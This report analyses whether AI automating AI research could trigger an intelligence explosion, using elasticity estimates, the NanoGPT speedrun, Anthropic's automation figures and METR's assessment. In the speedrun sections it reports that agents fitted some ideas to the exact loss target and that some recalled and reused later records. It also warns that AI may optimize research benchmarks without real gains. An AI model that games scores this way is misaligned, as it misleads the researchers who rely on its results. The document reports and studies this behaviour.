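Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, compute and the cost of renting chips. They then tested how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay.

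Compute use rose so much that compute's share of spending went up. By the reasoning above, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers must then be above 1, and Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58. If that is right, a laboratory with enough automated researchers could keep making progress without more chips.

But researchers may need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than a fixed amount of compute. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models become 100 times as big. An experiment at 1% of the size of the largest model then costs 10 times as much as before. If the laboratory responds by spending a larger share of its budget on compute, the most natural explanation is that its researchers can't do without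 these experiments.

When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the size of the largest models, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. They note that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the answer. It did change, which favors the second estimate, but the data behind that estimate are worse. They had no figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate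 badly wrong. Even the ratio for 2024 is doubtful, since another estimate is that most of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments.

The second version also fits badly with the rest of the evidence. If labor can't replace experiments, and the number of experiments stayed the same for ten years, then research effort hardly grew. Under the law of motion, steady progress with constant effort means β is zero and ideas have not been getting harder to find. Either the number of experiments wasn't constant, or labor can replace experiments more easily than estimated, or much of the measured progress came directly from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

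The choice between the versions matters more for r than any dispute over growth rates. With an elasticity above 1, r can be compared directly with the threshold of 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, r must first be multiplied by labor's share of research spending, so a share of one third would cut Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 for language models to about 0.6. With an elasticity below 1, progress can't keep accelerating forever on fixed hardware, however high r is, unless β is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to produce an explosion. A high r could still produce a period of rapid acceleration before the hardware limit took effect.

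### Ways around the bottleneck

The most detailed case against a hard limit is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It responds to critics who borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies that progress could never exceed about 6 times its present speed. Forethought thinks this elasticity is too low, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could choose experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, remove waste from every part of the code and learn more from small tests. A washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. The manufacturing estimates also come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster.

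Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if the experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because the same efficiency gain improves those models too. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI compute, yet progress in algorithms did not slow.

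That is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but weaker than it looks, because the world's total includes chips that never belonged to a leading laboratory. A few companies now own a growing share of that total, so the number of large experiments at those companies may not have fallen.

The findings on scale complicate the argument for small experiments, because a method that helps only large models may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. In Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by measuring how performance changed across many sizes of small model, which they trained in three days on eight older GPUs. A laboratory could screen new ideas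 the same way, although the wide range of their extrapolation suggests the results would be imprecise.

Forethought's best guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The ceiling would then be at least about 30 times today's speed and would matter little in the early stages. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. They think compute's effect depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which nobody yet knows.

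### Trials that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how much compute limits progress. Organizers could randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and compare how much each group improved a model. If groups with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, compute would be less of a bottleneck than many people fear. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones.

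Cunningham and colleagues would ideally randomize how much labor and compute each team gets. Because this is expensive, they suggest replacing some of the human labor with AI agents. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers might not be precise enough to estimate the elasticity. By the formula above, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. A manager is unlikely to know the answer that accurately, and it would be hard to measure in a small trial. Larger changes would be more informative. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth would reduce its progress to 18% of the usual rate if the elasticity is 0.5, but only to 43% if it is 2. A laboratory could also make this cut without hiring anyone.

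Testing whether methods keep working at frontier scale is harder because it requires a frontier-sized training run. Only a few companies can afford one, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how far compute limits their progress. They say that estimating r better also requires data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

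## The NanoGPT speed record, by people and by AI agents

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Every record run uses eight H100 GPUs, so better chips cannot explain the gains. AI agents now work on the same task, and researchers have begun to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money.

### Two years of records

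The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) require the model to reach a loss of 3.28 or less on a held-out sample of web text. In May 2024, a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer and the number format, but not the text the model learns from. Because results vary from run to run, a new record usually needs enough repeat runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

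| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting code |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 8 November 2024 | 7.8 minutes | 16-bit numbers inside the network |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster code for relating distant pieces of text |
| 13 January 2025 | 3.1 minutes | 8-bit numbers in the output layer |
| July 2025 | 2.9 minutes | Newer version of PyTorch, the standard AI library |
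| October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many changes to the network, optimizer and GPU code |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | Work by the company Recursive, using AI |

Muon, which evens out each update to the network so that a few directions don't dominate, cut training time by 21%. Large single gains also came late. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) saved 5.6 seconds, mostly by giving the network a stored set of numbers for each pair of neighboring pieces of text. Other records came from handling the data better, such as by starting each batch at the beginning of a document.

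By October 2025 the model needed 0.73 billion pieces of text to reach the target, down from 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction. Training had become 19 times as fast, so the computers were processing each piece only about 1.4 times as fast as at the start. Most of the speedup therefore came from the model learning more from each piece of text.

### Whether the easy gains ran out

The record times imply these average gains in speed:

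| Period | New records | Gain per record | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 19 | 15% | 42% |
| January to July 2025 | 5 | 1.2% | 1% |
| July to October 2025 | 16 | 1.3% | 6% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 37 | 1.4% | About 11% |
| March to June 2026 | | | About 4% |

(The second row leaves out re-timings that added about five seconds to the record.)

Much of the early progress came from applying existing research, so the drop from 15% to about 1% per record is weaker evidence of fishing out than it appears. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it 3 times as fast, and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, compared with a third of the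 later ones.

The 31-fold gain over those 77 records is therefore a poor guide to the pace of AI research. METR cites two estimates that the number of operations needed to match GPT-2 has fallen only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019. The better-known 700-fold reduction since GPT-2 measures time on fixed hardware, so it also includes gains from using the chips more fully.

After January 2025 the gain per record stayed almost constant, but monthly progress sped up because the number of records rose from about one a month to about eight. Ideas had not run out during the near-standstill in the first half of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the changes that ended the near-standstill. By its rough estimates, new machine-learning ideas saved about 19 seconds and engineering saved about 9.

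Contestants can combine several small improvements until the total is worth submitting, so a constant gain per record does not show that improvements stayed equally easy to find. To estimate β, we need to know how much work went into each record.

### What a 1% improvement costs

In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how much work the speed gains took by interviewing two leading contestants and asking an AI model to estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. The contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8%. From both sources, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

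That cost showed no upward trend as training time halved from three minutes to a minute and a half, so β would be about zero. METR calls the result surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

The evidence that the effort required stayed flat is weak. The AI model's estimates bore little relation to the contestants' own. One estimate was about 7 hours for a record that had taken 40, so the estimates could easily have missed a real increase. The contestants said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their own tools and intuition had improved. The estimates also leave out people who tried but never set a record.

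A small gain can take a lot of work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen lines of work in spring 2026, most of which made the results worse. The idea that worked saved 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. According to djdumpling, adding a new part is easier than replacing an existing one, because a replacement has to beat a version that experts have tuned for months. Ideas can get harder to find in this way, since each improvement raises the standard for the next.

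The whole history gives a very different β. METR estimates that contestants spent about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. The first $50,000 of work produced a 14-fold speed-up, and the remaining $200,000 produced little more than a doubling. With λ at 1, the law of motion fits those totals if β is about 1.9, which makes r about 0.5. But this β is too high, because the count of early hours leaves out the outside research that contestants imported. The contest therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1.

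The contest fixes the hardware for the record run but doesn't limit the computing that contestants use to test ideas. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. That equals about 5% to 14% of the value of their time, assuming 24 hours of work per record, the average for the six. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. The leading AI companies, by contrast, spend more on computing than on researchers.

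### AI agents enter the contest

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 19 past records, with optional hints. By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of those systems found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but it rated most recent human contributions the same way. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded the AI contributions. In June, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive's AI work had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3% speedup.

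The fullest account of AI agents working on the speedrun is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For two weeks, the company ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on a version of the contest in which contestants try to use the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

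The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they failed to improve on the baseline. They also relied on human contestants, who were publishing new optimizers during the same weeks, and Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times. The agents sometimes abandoned a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, so they may have discarded some good ideas.

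### The expenditure horizon

METR's July study compares agents with people by cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets the agent would achieve more than the person, and at larger budgets less.

METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of running the model and its experiments. The models started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and had 32 GPUs for up to five days. METR then reran the models' solutions many times, because an agent that tests hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck.

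The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. People would have improved speed by about 4% for $10,000, at $2,500 for each 1%.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

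| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The measured gains are more reliable than the horizons, but they also include some changes of little value. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, which accounted for 50% to 60% of the speed-up. Others worked only because the agent had fitted them to the exact loss target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but praised a few ideas, including GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

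Some features of the test may have made the agents look worse than they are. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged waste, though it doubts that the agents would have found much larger gains with a cheaper setup. The starting code already included improvements by other agents. METR also tested agents working alone, so the results don't measure what people can achieve with their help.

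### The apple-picking model

Running an AI agent twice may not double the benefit, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to apples hanging at different heights. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while an agent picks quickly but reaches only the low ones.

Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on agents. People find apples at rate p and agents at rate q. Then

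share of apples left = h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 undiscovered improvements and an agent can reach 20 of them. With each $1,000 of funding, the agent finds half of the remaining improvements it can reach, while people find 5% of all remaining improvements.

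| Money spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 15 | 9.8 |
| $4,000 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| $10,000 | 20 | 40 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is just over $4,000. Spending another $4,000 on it yields only about one more improvement, because there are hardly any left that it can find.

The best plan is to use the agent first and then switch to people. After $2,000 spent on the agent, 85 improvements remain, but the agent can reach only five of them. Another $1,000 would yield 2.5 improvements if spent on the agent and 4.3 if spent on people. If a new agent then arrives that can reach 40 of the original 100, 25 of those 40 are still unfound, and it finds about 12 with its first $1,000. Progress comes in bursts as new models arrive, though frequent releases would smooth it out.

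In the Jones model, by contrast, research effort is a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, this means enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the apple example, unlimited spending on the agent never achieves more than people would for about $4,350. Cunningham and Shetty show that the two models can be combined so that human effort alone has a constant r, as in the Jones model, while the returns to agent effort fall toward zero.

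Agents could still produce self-sustaining acceleration if their discoveries made the next agent more capable. Without human help, each improvement would have to enable agents to find more than one new improvement. Whether that happens depends on how many undiscovered ideas are just beyond the agents' current ability, which nobody has measured.

The evidence fits the model fairly well. Agents in METR's study made quick early gains and then slowed, and Prime Intellect's agents kept improving when people supplied new ideas. But even when spending reached thousands of dollars, each doubling still brought the newer AI models a roughly similar gain, whereas the model predicts that these gains should eventually disappear. The model also assumes that human discoveries never create new low apples, and Tadepalli notes that it treats AI labor as abundant, which leaves out the cost of running the agents.

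An agent's value also depends on how many easy improvements others have left. In spring 2026 Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on well-studied problems. METR's highest horizon, $3,300, is equivalent to only 22 hours of such work. On nanochat, a larger project that its creator Andrej Karpathy had tuned by hand, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. Together, these reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

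### From a small contest to frontier research

Some ideas from the contest have proved useful at far larger scale. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, adopted Muon. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun. Training a nanochat model that outperforms the original GPT-2 now takes about $73 of computing, while training GPT-2 itself took about $43,000 in 2019. Jordan and colleagues scaled up the October 2024 version of the speedrun to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576. They accept that some of the contest's tricks probably won't work in much larger models.

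A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is more skeptical and compares the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow a common bacterium. That seems too dismissive given Muon's success, but the contest does favor ideas that produce gains quickly. The students' record run had only about 1,450 training steps, and several of the optimizers they rejected need longer than that to start working. Such methods might help in a frontier training run, but nobody would learn that from the contest.

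The most important difference is the cost of testing. At the prices Karpathy paid, an 80-second run on eight GPUs costs about 50 cents, while METR notes that testing a pretraining method on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars. Cheap tests help agents here, as they did with SAT solvers. The contest also fixes the training text, which rules out gains from better data, though these may account for much of the recent progress in language models. Finally, the contest supplies a single score, whereas researchers at a laboratory often have to decide what to measure.

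AI companies may also have trained their models on the contest. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, some recalled later records and reused them, so the main study started from a March 2026 record instead. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that AI systems might become much better at optimizing research benchmarks without improving as much at other work. The agents' results are therefore more informative about parts of AI research that can be scored quickly and cheaply, such as speeding up GPU code or improving prompts, than about designing the next frontier model.

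## Frontier laboratories as AI does more of the research

AI agents also work on frontier models at the companies that build them, and Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research these agents do. Its records from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough natural test, because progress should have sped up if AI raised Anthropic's research effort far above the old trend.

Suppose that before AI agents, efficiency grew 3-fold a year while effort grew 2.5-fold, and that λ is 1. Under the law of motion, if effort suddenly doubled and then resumed its old growth rate, efficiency would at first grow twice as fast, a rate that compounds to 9-fold over a year. But the laboratory would use up the easier ideas sooner, and half of the extra speed would disappear in about five months. To sustain the doubled speed for a whole year, effort would have to reach about five times its old trend by the end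 of that year.

### Code, surveys and tasks

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

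Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. The company would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of research.

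Coding is also only part of research. Suppose it makes up half, every new line of code is as useful as the old ones, and the other half doesn't speed up. The formula used earlier for labor and compute then gives 2.8 times the output if the elasticity between the two halves is 1, and 1.8 times if it is 0.5.

Surveys of staff give higher figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average in informal polls on the company's messaging system was about 12 times. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

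A September 2026 post, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, introduced a task-based measure of AI's role in research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously but was at least a collaborator in over 90%.

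The rise from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates the change in research effort. Claude either leads a task or doesn't, so one moderately better model can take the lead on many more tasks at once. If the 26% had needed no human time and the rest had taken as long as before, the staff could have done only 1.35 times as much. For a 4-fold gain, AI would also have to make the remaining 74% about three times as fast.

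Effort is hard to measure in tests too. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But the company warns that the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains. On the heavily tuned NanoGPT code, the best agent in METR's July study gained only about 1.5%.

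### From faster staff to faster progress

When researchers become more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much smaller. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research guesses that about 5-fold would be enough, and understands another group's forecasting model to imply about 8-fold.

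If progress rises as a fixed power of labor speed, these figures give:

| Labor speed-up that doubles progress | Exponent on labor | Progress if labor is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| 8-fold | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 40-fold | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

The earlier formula gives the middle exponent if labor accounts for a third of research spending and the elasticity is 1. So even if the March survey was right, progress might have been only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

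### METR's estimate of the speed-up

From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the result. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and includes models that the company has not released. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

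| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks of the kind a benchmark can score, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to other work.

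METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But the evidence for this guess is mostly secret, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program.

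Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, with a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

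### A faster trend, a single jump or a late start

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace. Such a jump could come from a one-time decision to build a larger model. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation because they continue the steeper trend.

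In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that the points also fit a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. On this reading, Anthropic still sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more serious alternative in a comment on the METR assessment, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they were still weak. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up only once, by about the same amount, in late 2025.

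METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 1.4-fold figure for all developers could mean that the whole industry has sped up again since reasoning models arrived. It could also mean that Anthropic, whose trend nostalgebraist describes as somewhat steeper than OpenAI's, has taken the lead. The next year of data should help distinguish the causes, because growing help from AI should make the new slope steeper, whereas the benefit of a late start would leave it constant.

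### Why the index is hard to read

A capability index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide how far apart an easy test and a hard one lie on the scale, and that choice affects the shape of the trend. According to Brinsa, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 because it tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well.

A straight line on an index of model capability is weak evidence of steady progress. Suppose the index rises from 100 to 115 one year and to 130 the next. If the amount of research a model can do doubles with every 15 points, the line represents steady exponential growth. If the amount doubles over the first 15 points and quadruples over the next 15, growth is accelerating. If the amount is proportional to the score, growth has slowed from 15% to 13%.

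This is why measures of the same period give different results. Epoch AI's public index shows a 90% speed-up in April 2024, while METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, shows a 40% speed-up six months later.

The index also mixes algorithms with compute. In the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to a similar index, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year produces nearly half of the yearly rise. If compute kept growing at the same pace, as METR believes, algorithms and data would have to account for all of the extra slope. Applied to METR's figures, the equation gives these rough results:

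| Slope of the index, relative to the old trend | Efficiency gain per year needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6-fold |
| 1.1 | 8-fold |
| 1.4 | 22-fold |
| 1.9 | 110-fold |

A 110-fold gain in one year is hard to believe. Even Anson Ho's 80% range, the widest mentioned so far, ends at 50-fold. More likely, later points on the index no longer correspond to the same amount of compute as earlier ones, for example because reasoning training raises benchmark scores more than pretraining does. A doubled slope therefore should not count as a doubled rate of efficiency growth in the formula for r.

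Pretraining loss has a better-defined unit, because it measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss fell over time at both companies, but it excludes the effects of reinforcement learning after pretraining, where much of the recent speed-up may have occurred. It also falls when a company merely uses more compute, so outsiders would need to know how much compute was used for each point to calculate efficiency.

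METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam published the best-known skeptical case, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), less than six weeks before METR's assessment. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but saw no sign of a runaway acceleration and estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, so higher scores bring sharply diminishing returns. Companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace of progress, and may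 now need better AI just to maintain it.

Resources have grown, but that growth alone cannot answer the question, because computer chips also needed exponentially growing effort and their r is about 5. The answer depends on how fast the resources grew compared with the technology.

The size of the shortfall is also in dispute. Naam's estimate uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation puts the feedback at more than half the required strength. They also think it has been getting stronger. An average over the past few years would not show this, since Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work as recently as February 2026.

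At least for Anthropic, METR's findings count against Naam's view that progress was not speeding up. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included, but nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's change of pace in the public index too. Even if Naam is wrong about the recent pace, he could still be right about where it leads, because a company can speed up without the process sustaining itself. If AI raises research effort once and then stops improving the laboratory's output fast enough, the extra speed fades, as in the example at the start of this section.

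Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that its research will be almost completely automated by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those Claude already leads. Naam's doubts about real research apply most strongly to that assumption.

### Where the extra effort may have gone

Even a doubling of progress is small next to 8 times as much code, or a 12-fold gain in staff polls. Several explanations fit this gap, and they predict different things about a laboratory's internal records:

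| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Ideas have become harder to find | Researchers test more ideas for each one they keep, even with ample compute |
| Compute is limited | Finished experiments wait for chips, and extra chips help more than extra agents |
| People still do essential steps | Work piles up where people review code or choose experiments |
| The benefits take time | Small test runs improve well before new frontier models do |
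| The measures exaggerate effort | Teams without the newest AI produce nearly as many useful improvements |

If research effort rose suddenly and progress didn't speed up, harder ideas alone are a poor explanation. In the law of motion, progress speeds up as soon as effort rises, then slows as A grows. A high β can therefore explain why a speed-up fades, but not why it never happened. A low λ could explain that, if the extra researchers mostly repeated each other's work.

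There is good evidence that people still do essential steps of the research. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. It also tested Claude's judgment on 129 occasions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the April 2026 model's next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's step only about 20% of the time. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

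One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that some results also fail to carry over to larger models. The company asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the stronger model's potential they recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size. It would count as a great success in a measure of research output, although it may have done little for the next frontier model.

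Delays probably affect METR's estimate less than estimates based on public data, because METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's staff could use it, not by its public release. Some delay remains, because the work that a new model speeds up goes into later models.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the three kinds of data that would help most: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first would replace the index with a measure of A, and the second would show whether compute had become scarcer relative to labor. A laboratory could also give some teams last year's model for a month and compare how many improvements it adopts from them and from other teams, which would measure the extra effort without surveys.

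Some of this information already exists. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company removed them from the published assessment because they could help competitors move faster.

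## Duplicated effort in a large research workforce

AI agents that mostly repeat each other's work could greatly increase a laboratory's research effort without speeding up progress much. The duplication exponent, λ, measures this loss. It mattered little for the long-run estimates of r, but when a workforce grows suddenly, the pace of progress at first rises by the increase in effort raised to the power λ:

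| λ | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort | 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |

The bottom row is close to the value fitted for Stockfish.

Two fields can both have an r of 1 even if λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.4 in the other. As long as effort grows steadily, their records look the same. If both suddenly get 100 times as many researchers, progress speeds up 100-fold in the first and about 6-fold in the second. Both technologies eventually become 100 times as good as they would otherwise have been, but the second takes much longer to get there.

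### Why people duplicate work

Doubling the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, because a second factory can make the same goods. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. When two teams race for the same result, the slower team's work is mostly wasted, though the loss is smaller if the teams take different routes. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that parallel projects in computer chip research may rediscover the same innovations, but adds that competing solutions will rarely be identical and that researchers can often combine them.

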